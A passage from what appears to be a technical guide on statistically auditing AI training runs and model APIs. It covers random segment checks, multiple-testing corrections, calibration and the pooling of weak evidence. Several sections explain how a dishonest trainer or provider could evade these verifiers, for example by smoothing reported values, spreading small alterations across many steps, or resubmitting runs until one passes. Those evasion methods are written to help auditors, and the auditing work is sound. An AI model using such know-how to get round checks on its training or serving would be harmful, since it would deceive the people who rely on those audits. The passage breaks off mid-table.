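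Revealing the verifier's choices during the run can also let the trainer cheat. To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer commit after each pass through the data, learn which segments from that pass the verifier wants, and delete the rest. But if the verifier always checks exactly ten segments, a trainer who has seen all ten choices can fake the rest of the run without risk. They suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer can't use earlier choices to predict later ones. Their experiments didn't test this part of the design, because they drew all the segments at the start of each run and didn't implement the commitments.

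Finally, the commitment has to cover the model the customer receives. Otherwise a trainer could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model. Su and colleagues prevent this by requiring the first checkpoint to match the agreed starting model, the last to match the delivered one, and each segment to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. SciCheck as described doesn't require this, though its developers note that comparing the hashes would be enough to enforce it.

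### Checking suspicious segments more often

A verifier may want to check unusual-looking segments more often, as Proof-of-Learning does by re-executing the largest updates. But a trainer can predict a fixed rule like this and tamper with segments the rule doesn't select. Berghoff considers favouring segments with large changes in weights or performance, but says an attacker could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change evenly.

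Xia and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of choosing steps partly at random. Their verifier ranks steps by how far the reported loss (the model's error on its training data) and update size deviate from the run's typical values. It draws about 80% of its checks from the top 15% of this ranking and the rest from all remaining steps. They altered five of 200 steps in runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, either quadrupling the learning rate or skipping the update, and repeated each experiment three times.

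| Selection and tampering | Altered steps in the top 15% | Chance that 10 checks include an altered step | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, learning rate quadrupled | 3, 3 and 3 of 5 | 64% in each run | 19 in each run |
| Ranked, updates skipped | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 5%, 30% and 5% | 92, 33 and 92 |
| Uniformly random, either kind | – | 23% | 74 |

Ranking helped greatly when the tampering caused a visible disturbance, and usually hurt when it didn't. In timed audits of a smaller model, it cut the verifier's time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. The time savings are optimistic because the experimenters chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered. A dishonest trainer can also report smoothed values. When the experimenters smoothed the reported values for the altered steps, none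 of those steps remained in the top group, and the verifier again needed 92 checks.

The safest approach is to use the (1 − *s*)ᵏ formula to set the number of uniformly random checks, then add any targeted checks on top. With 29 random checks, the verifier catches 95% of runs in which 10% of the segments are faked, wherever the trainer hides the tampering. If the total number of checks is fixed, using most of them on suspicious segments lowers that guaranteed detection rate.

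### How long a segment should be

The trainer must store a checkpoint at the end of each segment, so longer segments require less storage. Su and colleagues modelled a fine-tuning run of a million steps, in which five verifiers each replay 5% of the steps. With a checkpoint after every step, the trainer stores about 91 tebibytes, and training and verification together require 16 times as much computation as training alone. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, storage falls to 46 gibibytes, and verification adds 14% to the computation required for training.

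The chance of replaying any particular step is 5% in both cases. But longer segments can make tampering harder to detect, because honest rounding differences build up over more steps and the verifier has to widen the tolerance. In one set of attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B, the attacker made the largest changes that a given test would accept. When the test measured the distance between final weights, no attacks succeeded with segments of up to five steps, but 31% did with 400 steps and all did with 2,000. A test that compared gradients instead of weights, with its tolerance set separately for each segment length, blocked every attack at these lengths. A verifier should therefore measure both false alarms and missed tampering at the segment length it will use.

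## Allow for thousands of layers, checkpoints and providers

Re-executing a segment usually gives the verifier many results, because each layer of the model can be compared separately. A verifier who compares 100 layers at each of 1,000 checkpoints makes 100,000 comparisons. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per comparison, an honest run produces about 1,000 false flags. An accuser who showed only the ten highest scores could make an honest trainer look guilty. The same problem arises when a verifier screens many providers or tests one provider in many ways.

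### Family-wise error and false discovery

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a whole set of tests. If *m* independent tests of honest work each have a false-alarm rate of α, then

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With α = 1%, this is about 10% for ten tests, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. A screening method with a 10% false discovery rate may raise several false flags, as long as it raises about nine true flags for each false one on average.

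If a single failed comparison is enough to accuse a trainer, the verifier should limit the family-wise error rate, because one false alarm among the 100,000 comparisons makes the accusation wrong. If the verifier is locating the altered part of a run and only needs a list of segments to re-execute, limiting the false discovery rate is enough, because re-executing each unaltered segment on the list takes only a little computation. If the accusation will name particular segments, limiting the family-wise rate is safer.

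The false discovery rate suits screening many providers to decide which to investigate. It is less suited to deciding which to name publicly, because an honest provider on a published list of ten suffers the full harm of a false accusation even if the other nine are guilty.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Three standard procedures start from *m* p-values and a permitted error rate α.

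Bonferroni's method flags every test with a p-value of at most α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag, is no more than the sum of the tests' individual false-flag probabilities, so it is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. This holds for any dependence between the tests.

*Holm's* method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and flags all those before it. Suppose *h* of the tests concern honest work. The method can flag at most *m* − *h* others before it reaches the first of these, so the limit for that one is at most α/*h*. The chance that any of the *h* honest p-values falls below α/*h* is at most α. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, and it never flags fewer tests.

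The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method also sorts the p-values. It finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the *k* smallest. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together in a certain way.

The next table applies all three methods to ten providers, with α = 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
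|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 to 0.0500 | 0.0300 to 0.0500 |

Bonferroni flags one provider, Holm flags two, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The third provider's p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the method still flags it because the fourth provider's p-value is below its limit. With no correction, the verifier would flag five.

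*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Holm's method to compare seven services hosting a DeepSeek model with a trusted reference. It sent each service 600 single-token requests, spread over 12 fixed prompts, and calculated the p-values from 20,000 simulated honest audits. An adjusted p-value is the smallest family-wise error rate at which Holm's method would flag a test. The developer's own service, included as a control, passed with an adjusted p-value of 0.515. All six third-party services failed, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.00035.

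The six values are identical even though the evidence varied in strength, with measured deviations that differed almost fivefold. This is because 20,000 simulations can't produce a p-value much below 1 in 20,000, and multiplying that by the number of tests, seven, gives 0.00035. With 100,000 tests, the same simulations could not have flagged anything. Wu and colleagues also caution that their test does not show what a service changed or whether anyone intended it.

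The choice of error rate matters more as the number of providers grows. In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 providers tamper with μ = 3, a threshold of 2.33 catches seven or eight of the tamperers but also flags about ten honest providers. Benjamini–Hochberg with a false discovery rate of 10% would typically set the threshold near 3.35, and would flag three or four tamperers and an average of 0.4 honest providers. Bonferroni with a family-wise error rate of 10% would set it at 3.72 and catch only two or three tamperers.

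But the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the other providers' results. If 100 of the 1,000 providers tampered, the threshold would fall to about 2.4, and an honest provider's chance of being falsely flagged would rise from 0.04% to 0.8%. This raises the same fairness problem as a prior based on group membership, and is another reason to use the method to choose whom to investigate rather than whom to accuse.

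*Model Equality Testing* tested 31 endpoints from nine providers at the 1% level and flagged 11. It used Bonferroni's method to combine the results for endpoints tested with three sets of prompts, but it describes no correction for the number of endpoints. If none of the 31 had been tampered with, the test would have flagged 0.31 of them on average, with a 27% chance of flagging at least one. Chance therefore can't explain 11 flags, but a provider with a borderline result could reasonably ask for a correction for the number of endpoints.

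The same audit accepted weights at either of two precisions, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. Using two tests this way needed no correction, because requiring a party to fail every test can only reduce false alarms. Flagging a party for failing any one test increases them.

### Thresholds far out in the tail

For a family-wise error rate of 1% over 100,000 comparisons, Bonferroni's method allows each comparison a false-alarm rate of one in ten million. In the standard example, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 5.2. If tampering shifts the score in a single comparison by μ = 3, the detection rate falls from 75% to 1.4%. A 75% detection rate would then require a shift of about 5.9, nearly twice as large.

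The threshold of 5.2 also relies on honest scores following a normal distribution far beyond the range anyone has measured. Suppose one honest comparison in 10,000 takes an unusual path through the hardware or software, and its score has ten times the usual spread. At a threshold of 2.33, the false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.004%. At 5.2, the rate is about 300 times higher than the normal model predicts, and an honest run produces three false flags on average. A verifier who calibrated on 1,000 comparisons would have a 90% chance of seeing no unusual ones. Supporting the normal model's rate directly would take 30 million independent honest comparisons with no false alarm (see the calibration table).

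People who monitor many services sometimes set a much higher threshold than the normal model requires. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They looked for changes in the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its reply. They counted a change only when their score was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also above a fixed minimum, and they found 37 likely changes. Even if every response had been a separate test, a normal model with Bonferroni's method would have required only about 5.7 standard deviations for a 1% family-wise error rate. The higher threshold protects against heavy tails but misses small changes, and converting it into a false-alarm rate requires knowing how often scores get that high when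 a service has not changed.

### Calibrate the largest score in a run

Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem, because they test thousands of neighbouring points whose measurements are related. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out, a family-wise error occurs exactly when the largest score among the honest comparisons exceeds the threshold. The verifier therefore only needs to know how large the largest score in an honest run tends to be, and can do without the tail of each comparison's score distribution or how the layers depend on one another.

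To find out, the verifier carries out many complete honest runs, calculates all the scores for each, and keeps only the largest. The largest score in the run under audit then has the p-value

p = (1 + number of honest runs whose largest score is at least as high) / (n + 1),

where *n* is the number of honest runs. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) gives this formula for detecting outliers in general. It works because an honest run under audit is just one more honest run, and each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. For a p-value of 1%, the verifier needs at least 99 honest runs, and the audited run must score higher than all of them.

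This approach can also detect more tampering than Bonferroni's method when layers' scores rise and fall together. For 100 independent layers in the standard example, a 1% family-wise error rate requires a threshold of about 3.72. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.8, the largest score exceeds 3.25 only 1% of the time, so the verifier can lower the threshold to 3.25. The lower threshold raises the detection rate from 61% to 77% for tampering that shifts one layer's score by 4.

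The scores must first be on a common scale. If one of the 100 layers has three times the honest spread of the others, that layer alone raises the threshold to about 7. The chance of detecting a shift of 5 in one of the other layers then falls from 90% to 2%. The verifier can prevent this by dividing each layer's discrepancy by that layer's honest spread, measured on separate runs.

The 1% guarantee is an average over the sets of honest runs that the verifier might collect. If the verifier sets the threshold at the highest of 99 honest runs, there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the verifier still needs the 299 runs calculated earlier.

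The same weakness affects a verifier who screens many providers against one calibration set of honest runs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that sharing the set makes the p-values dependent. If the honest runs happen to have low scores, every provider looks more suspicious. The Benjamini–Hochberg method still limits the false discovery rate on average across calibration sets, but *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found in simulations that the limit held for a particular set only if that set was very large. With the paper's corrected p-values, the limit held for at least 90% of the users who each collected their own calibration data, but the tests detected fewer outliers.

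The main drawback is the cost of the honest runs, since few verifiers could afford to train even a medium-sized language model 99 times. A cheaper method is to treat each segment as the unit and record its largest layer score. If the verifier checks 29 segments and allows a family-wise error rate of 1%, each segment can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.034%, which requires 2,899 honest segments. Three honest runs of 1,000 segments each would supply them.

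This saving is justified only if segments from a few runs are representative of honest segments in general. They may not be, because rounding differences can change as the learning rate falls during training, and one run may be noisier than another throughout. The tolerances that Nguyen and colleagues calculated for one architecture varied so much between reference runs that a tester would learn little about a fourth run from thousands of segments from three others.

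### Shuffle the labels instead

A *permutation test* can sometimes replace the honest runs. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that rearranging the data would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*).

A verifier who has answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model can shuffle the labels "service" and "copy" among answers to the same prompt. Each answer must keep a single label, because the tokens within it depend on one another. If the service is honest, the shuffled data are as likely as the real data. For each shuffle, the verifier recalculates every score and records the largest. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose largest score is at least as high as the largest score in the real data. With 1,000 arrangements,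 the p-value can be as low as 0.001, which is low enough because the verifier is running one test instead of thousands.

The same idea works for a training segment. The verifier re-runs the segment 99 times on equipment like the trainer's, giving 100 results including the trainer's. Each result's score is its largest layer discrepancy from the average of the other 99. If the trainer was honest, its result has a 1% chance of scoring highest, whatever the distribution or the dependence between layers. To check 29 segments together, the verifier shuffles the trainer's label within each segment and records the largest score among the 29 labelled results. This takes 2,871 segment re-runs, nearly three times the computation of a 1,000-segment training run but far less than 99 complete runs.

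Exchangeability fails if the trainer used a different type of GPU from the verifier, because an honest trainer's result could then be the odd one out every time. It can also fail if the verifier makes all 99 re-runs on one machine with its own peculiarities. Shuffling the results can't correct for these differences, because they always affect the same party.

The method has a good record where exchangeability holds. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* compared two ways of testing many points in images of mouse brains. Permutation kept the family-wise error rate at the intended level, but a formula based on assumptions about the smoothness of the images did not. The paper notes that the comparison somewhat favours permutation, because its standard of truth was also a permutation test.

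### How Proof-of-Learning handled many tests

The verification rule in the original Proof-of-Learning scheme of 2021 does not adjust for the number of tests. After each pass through the training data, or *epoch*, the verifier re-executes a fixed number of the largest updates. If any result is further than a distance δ from the trainer's checkpoint, the whole proof fails.

Jia and colleagues recommend setting δ between the largest error in reproducing honest work and the distance between two models trained from different starting weights. For a small image classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance, while repeating the entire run gave about 97%.

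In the paper, a run's probability of passing is the product of its probabilities of passing each check. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest updates, an honest run of 200 epochs with one check per epoch has only a 13% chance of passing. To keep false rejections of honest runs below 1%, each check could wrongly reject at most about one update in 20,000.

Setting δ above the largest honest error addresses this, and is a simple form of calibrating on the largest score. But the largest error in a few honest runs is a weak basis for a strict claim. With nine honest runs, for example, a tenth honest run has a 10% chance of producing a larger error than any of them. The verifier can add a margin, but this also lets forgeries with larger errors pass.

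The problem grows when one model builds on another. To prove the origin of a fine-tuned model, the trainer must also prove the origin of the model it started from, and so on back to the first model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of success "degrades multiplicatively with each usage". If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of ten proofs passes about 60% of the time.

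The scheme also tests whether the starting weights were random. For each layer, a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the weights with the distribution the trainer claims to have drawn them from. The verifier may reject the proof if any layer's p-value is below the chosen level, which was 1% in the experiments. The paper argues that this needs no correction for multiple tests because the layers usually start from independent random draws, and recommends Bonferroni's method only if they don't.

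This is a mistake, because independent tests also accumulate false alarms. With 20 independent honest layers, each tested at 1%, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With 50 layers it is 39%. If all the layers were copies of one another, they would pass or fail together and the rate would stay at 1%. Bonferroni's method is valid in both cases. For 20 layers, it lowers each layer's limit from 1% to 0.05%.

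The correction would have weakened the scheme very little. Jia and colleagues tried to forge a random start by taking a model trained for only 50 steps and running those steps backwards. The lowest p-value among a forged start's layers was typically around 10⁻²⁸ or smaller, so the forgeries would have failed under any reasonable correction.

A rule can also tolerate some failures within a run. The statistical screen in SciCheck gives every training step an anomaly score and rejects the run only if too large a share of steps score above a limit. An honest run can then pass despite a few odd steps, but a trainer who alters only a few steps may also pass.

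### Count every test, including the unpublished ones

Layers and checkpoints are the easiest tests to count, but a verifier should also count each distance measure, set of prompts and segment length. Trying five distance measures at the 1% level and reporting the worst result can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 5%. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* similarly advises brain-imaging researchers to correct for every kind of measurement and every hypothesis, as well as for the number of points in the image.

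One way to reduce the number of tests is to combine several results into a single p-value before making any decision. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* does this for five multiple-choice questions asked repeatedly of a service, with a significance level fixed in advance. The correction then only needs to account for the number of services.

Repeated audits also add to the number of tests. If a verifier audits an honest provider every month at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false flag in five years is 45%. A verifier who watches one service continuously needs other methods, because the number of tests has no limit.

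Often no single person controls the number of tests. If 1,000 customers each test the same honest provider at the 1% level, about ten will get a p-value below 0.01. The other 990 have no reason to publish, so the public sees ten apparently independent accusations. The ten customers did nothing wrong, but their results are what we would expect if the provider were honest. Readers need to know how many customers ran the test to judge the accusations.

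A cheat can also benefit from selection. In the standard example with μ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33, a tampered run passes 25% of the time. A trainer who may submit four such runs and keep quiet about the failures has a 68% chance that at least one will pass. SciCheck is designed to prevent this. The trainer posts a complete description of each run to a tamper-evident ledger before training, and the ledger keeps every attempt and its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues note that the ledger doesn't record how the trainer arrived at that description, since trainers can experiment freely before posting it.

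Verifiers can bind themselves in a similar way through *pre-registration*, which means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. For an audit, the plan should list:

- the parties, segments or prompts to be tested, and how the verifier will select them
- the discrepancy scores and the honest deployments used to calibrate them
- the threshold, the error rate it controls and the full set of tests it covers
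- the treatment of missing data, failed requests and repeated attempts
- a promise to publish every result, including the passes.

If the plan would help a cheat, the verifier can publish only its hash and reveal the text after the audit.

Wu and colleagues used a similar safeguard. They fixed the prompts and answer categories beforehand and merged rare categories using only the reference model's probabilities, so the tested service's answers couldn't influence which categories they compared.

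A verifier that pre-registers its tests can still investigate something unexpected. Suppose a search through 100,000 comparisons finds an odd pattern in one layer. The verifier can write down a single prediction about that layer and test it on new data at the 1% level, without correcting for the original search. For a provider, new data means new requests. For a trainer, it means segments the verifier hasn't examined, which can confirm the pattern only if the tampering affected them too. Repeating the test guards against chance patterns, but an honest provider with unusual hardware will fail the second test for the same reason as the first.

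## Combine weak evidence in one audit

Correcting for many tests protects an honest trainer from one unlucky score, but it also helps a trainer who tampers slightly with every step. Suppose each altered step in the standard example has μ = 0.1. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a test of one such step detects the tampering only about 0.14% of the time. However, the tampering shifts all the scores in the same direction, so a verifier who adds them up can still detect it.

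### Adding log likelihood ratios

When steps are independent, the probability of all their results together is the product of the separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. For scores x₁ to xₙ in the standard example,

log LR = μ(x₁ + … + xₙ) − nμ²/2.

This formula depends on the scores only through their sum, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging runs with a high sum is the best test against an equal shift in every step, whatever the size of the shift. Dividing the sum by √n gives a combined score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for honest runs, and mean μ√n for tampered ones. A shift of μ in each of n steps is therefore as easy to detect as a shift of μ√n in a single score.

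A false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09. To detect 95% of tampered runs, the verifier needs the mean to be 1.64 above that, so μ√n must be about 4.735 and

n = (4.735 / μ)².

With μ = 0.1, this is about 2,242 steps. A typical tampered step multiplies the odds of tampering by only 1.005, but 2,242 of them typically multiply the odds by about 74,000. A run that barely reaches the threshold multiplies the odds by only about 31.

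Halving μ quadruples the number of steps required, so token-level tests such as DiFR need far more tokens to detect subtle departures than large ones.

### The square-root law

Let T = nμ be the total tampering in a run, measured in standard deviations of one step's honest score. The mean of the combined score is then T/√n, so a cheat who wants a constant chance of escaping can increase T only in proportion to √n. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the cheat must keep T below 1.81√n to keep the detection rate below 10%.

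| Steps, all checked | Largest shift per step | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 181 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 1,809 |

A trainer can hide ten times as much tampering in total in a run that is 100 times as long, but only a tenth as much per step. A trainer who skips computation to save money can therefore skip a smaller share of a longer run unnoticed. But if a hidden behaviour needs only a fixed total amount of tampering, a longer run makes that tampering easier to hide.

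Checking fewer steps also lets the trainer hide more. If the verifier re-executes *k* randomly chosen steps out of *n*, the limit on the total rises to 1.81n/√k. In a run of 10,000 steps, the trainer can hide 1,809 units if the verifier checks 100 steps, compared with 181 if it checks them all.

### When steps share an error

These calculations fail if the honest scores in a run tend to be high or low together, for example because the trainer's GPU rounds slightly differently from the verifier's. If every pair of steps has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ instead of n, and the mean of the combined score, in honest standard deviations, is

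nμ / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, the combined signal approaches μ/√ρ. With μ = 0.1 and a correlation of only 0.01, it never exceeds one standard deviation, however many steps the verifier adds. The next table uses a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The third column is for a verifier who corrects the threshold for the correlation, and the last column is for one who ignores the correlation.

| Steps | Detection rate, independent steps | Detection rate, correlation 0.01 | False-alarm rate if ignored |
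|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 2,242 | 95% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 38% |

If the scores have a correlation of 0.01 with each other, a verifier who assumes independence would flag about a quarter of honest runs at 2,242 steps while reporting a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Collecting more steps would raise the share of honest runs flagged. The correlation is also easy to miss, since it explains only 1% of the variation in any one score.

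If the dependence between steps fades as they get further apart, the verifier can group steps into blocks. Suppose neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, steps two apart 0.25, and so on. The variance of a long sum is then about three times what it would be if the steps were independent, so the verifier needs about 6,700 steps instead of 2,242, but the signal can still grow without limit as steps are added. To measure this variance, the verifier adds up the scores within blocks long enough to be nearly independent and treats each block's total as one observation. Blocks don't help with an error that affects the whole run.

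Calibrating the combined score on whole honest runs, as in the previous section, allows for such an error and corrects the false-alarm rate. But it can't recover the lost sensitivity, and the detection rate in the example stays below 2%.

To raise the ceiling, the verifier needs replays in which the shared error changes. Re-running the same steps on several machines averages out errors from the verifier's equipment, but not those in the trainer's reported result. If each party's equipment contributes half of the shared variance, unlimited replays raise the ceiling only from 1 to 1.4 standard deviations. A verifier who audits a provider can repeat the whole audit on different days and servers. If each repetition had a new shared error, about 23 long audits would together detect 95% of tampering at μ = 0.1.

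### Small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places

The plain sum is the best statistic when every step shifts by the same amount. If the trainer alters only a few steps, noise in the other steps' scores may hide the change. Several other methods give more weight to extreme scores.

*Stouffer's method* converts each step's p-value back into a normal score, adds the scores and divides by √n. In the standard example, the result equals the combined score above. *Fisher's method* adds −2 ln p over all steps and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. It gives more weight to very small p-values than Stouffer's method does. The *maximum* uses only the highest score, which amounts to Bonferroni's method.

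*Higher criticism* asks whether too many scores are moderately high. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic compares the two fractions:

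(fraction significant at level a − a) × √n / √(a(1 − a)).

For the psychologist it is −0.43. Donoho and Jin calculate it at every level *a* up to a limit, often one half, and take the largest value. In practice, the verifier sorts the p-values and evaluates the formula at each one, using the *i*-th smallest p-value as *a* and i/n as the fraction significant.

The next table compares the methods on a million independent scores, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The figures follow from the standard example.

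| Tampering | Sum or Stouffer | Fisher | Maximum | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shifted by 0.005 | 99.6% | 99% | 1% | over 50% |
| 300 scores shifted by 3 | 8% | 31% | 75% | over 99% |
| One score shifted by 8 | 1% | 1% | 99% | under 5% |

Summing the scores suits small, widespread changes, and taking their maximum suits a single large one. Higher criticism works best in between, where a few hundred scores are each too small to stand out among a million, but there are too many of them to attribute to chance.

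Donoho and Jin prove a version of this for very large *n*. If fewer than about √n of the scores are altered (roughly 1,000 in a million), and each shift μ is at most √(2 ln n), Fisher's method eventually fails. The maximum is as sensitive as any test can be only if fewer than about the fourth root of *n* are altered (roughly 32 in a million). Higher criticism is that sensitive throughout the range of sparse tampering they study, and using it doesn't require knowing how many scores are altered or by how much. When the shifts are small, the most informative place to count scores is near 2μ instead of μ, because honest scores become rare faster than altered ones at higher values.

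The table uses a variant of higher criticism that evaluates the formula only at p-values above 1/n. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations of 1,000 honest tests in which the 1% threshold was 3.95 for this variant and 10.08 for the original. The smallest p-value often makes the original statistic very large by chance. Leaving it out makes the test more stable, but the test then misses a single gross alteration. A verifier who is concerned about both kinds of tampering could also run the maximum test and divide the permitted false-alarm rate between the two tests.

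These thresholds assume independent steps and accurate p-values. The same 2015 review applies higher criticism to gene activity in leukaemia patients and gets a score of 6.1. Simulations based on the normal distribution give this score a p-value of about 0.00005, but comparing it with 1,000 random shuffles of the data gives about 0.01, 200 times larger. A verifier should likewise calibrate the combined statistic on honest runs or by shuffling, rather than with a formula.

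A combined test may also detect tampering without locating it. *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014) points out that rare, weak signals can be detectable as a group even when no method could identify them individually. Similarly, a verifier may have good evidence that a trainer altered some of a run's steps but be unable to identify any particular one.

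### What nuclear inspectors add up

So far, we have assumed a fixed pattern of tampering, but a real cheat can choose the pattern. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a plant operator might divert material a little at a time. In each accounting period, they take the opening stock, add the net amount delivered and subtract the closing stock. The result, called *material unaccounted for*, should be zero apart from measurement errors.

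Avenhaus and Zamir analyse an operator who wants to divert a total amount M over several periods and can divide it among them in any way. The best test, as in the earlier discussion of inspection games, adds up the discrepancies, here the unaccounted-for amounts from all the periods, with equal weights. If σ is the standard deviation of that sum for an honest operator, and z is the threshold in the same units (3.09 for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%), then

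detection rate = Φ(M/σ − z).

The plain sum rises by M however the operator schedules the diversion, so timing cannot reduce its detection rate. With unequal weights, the operator could divert more in the periods with less weight. The operator can also choose a schedule against which no test beats the plain sum, by diverting most in the periods whose measurement errors are most closely related to the error in the total. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the plain sum. When all periods have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, this schedule divides the diversion equally.

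Both results derived above follow from the formula. If the *n* periods are independent, σ grows as √n, which gives the square-root law. If they have a common positive correlation, σ eventually grows in proportion to *n*, which gives the ceiling.

In a nuclear plant, however, dependence between neighbouring periods helps the inspector. One period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so an error in measuring it enters the two balances with opposite signs and cancels in the sum. If the error in each stock measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and deliveries are measured exactly, the sum over 12 periods has a standard deviation of 1.4, the same as for one period. If the balances were independent, it would be 4.9.

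The result assumes that errors are normally distributed with known variances and correlations, and that their mean is zero when the operator is honest. It also assumes that the operator plans the diversion in advance, that only the total diverted matters, and that early detection has no extra value. Training and inference meet some of these conditions better than others.

The assumptions about planning and timing fit an audit of a finished training run, because the trainer has committed to the record before the verifier checks anything. They fit a continuing service less well. In Avenhaus and Zamir's two-period game, early detection matters and the operator can abandon the plan after the first period. In one example, the operator diverts 32% of the material in the first period instead of half, and the inspector gives that period's balance 0.83 times the weight of the second's.

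The assumption that only the total matters is reasonable for a trainer who wants to skip a given amount of computation, or a provider who wants to send a given number of requests to a cheaper model. It is doubtful for a trainer who wants to add a hidden behaviour, because the result may depend on which steps the trainer alters. Training also has no equivalent of the conservation of matter. Later steps can amplify or undo an earlier change to the weights, so the discrepancies measured in separate segments don't add up to the effect on the final model.

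It is hard to guarantee that honest scores average zero. If a hardware difference shifts every honest score by 0.01 standard deviations, the combined score over 100,000 steps rises by 3.16, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about half of honest runs. Rounding errors also may not be normally distributed. The sum of many weakly dependent errors is usually close to normal, but the verifier still has to estimate its mean and spread from honest runs.

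Distances create another problem because they have no sign. If tampering adds a small displacement to random rounding errors, the average squared distance rises by the square of that displacement, so halving the displacement cuts the rise to a quarter. A trainer who spreads a fixed total displacement over *n* steps would then shrink the combined signal by a factor of n√n instead of √n. The verifier can get closer to a material balance by adding up the signed differences for each weight across segments and measuring the size of the total only at the end. Small changes that consistently push the weights in one direction then accumulate.

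### Three tests that pool a service's answers

A single answer from an AI service usually says little about which model wrote it, so tests of services also have to combine weak evidence. The null hypothesis of the two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing* is that the service and a reference copy produce the same distribution of answers. The test's statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character:

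average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

This statistic is close to zero if both groups come from the same model and grows if answers resemble their own group more than the other group. The verifier gets a p-value by simulating honest audits or by shuffling the labels.

With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of quantized and watermarked models. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When a completely different model wrote the answers, the test detected every substitution except some between Llama models, which it detected about 75% of the time.

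The audit that flagged 11 of 31 endpoints dates from summer 2024 and covered four of Meta's Llama models. To reduce the influence of chance, the test's developers repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one set of prompts, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The audit couldn't show why. The models and services have since changed.

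Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, test the same null hypothesis but send each prompt to the service only once. They use 100 prompts taken from real conversations and generate 100 reference answers to each on a trusted copy. To score an answer, they find where each of its tokens ranks in the copy's order of likelihood, and average the logarithms of these ranks. They then work out what fraction of the reference answers score lower, breaking ties at random. If the service is honest, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the fractions sorted as r₁ to rₙ, the *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures how uneven they are:

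ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

They studied partial substitution by varying the share of requests that went to a quantized copy from 0 to 100%. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all these shares, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. Both tests used 100 requests to the service.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | *Model Equality Testing* |
|---|---|---|
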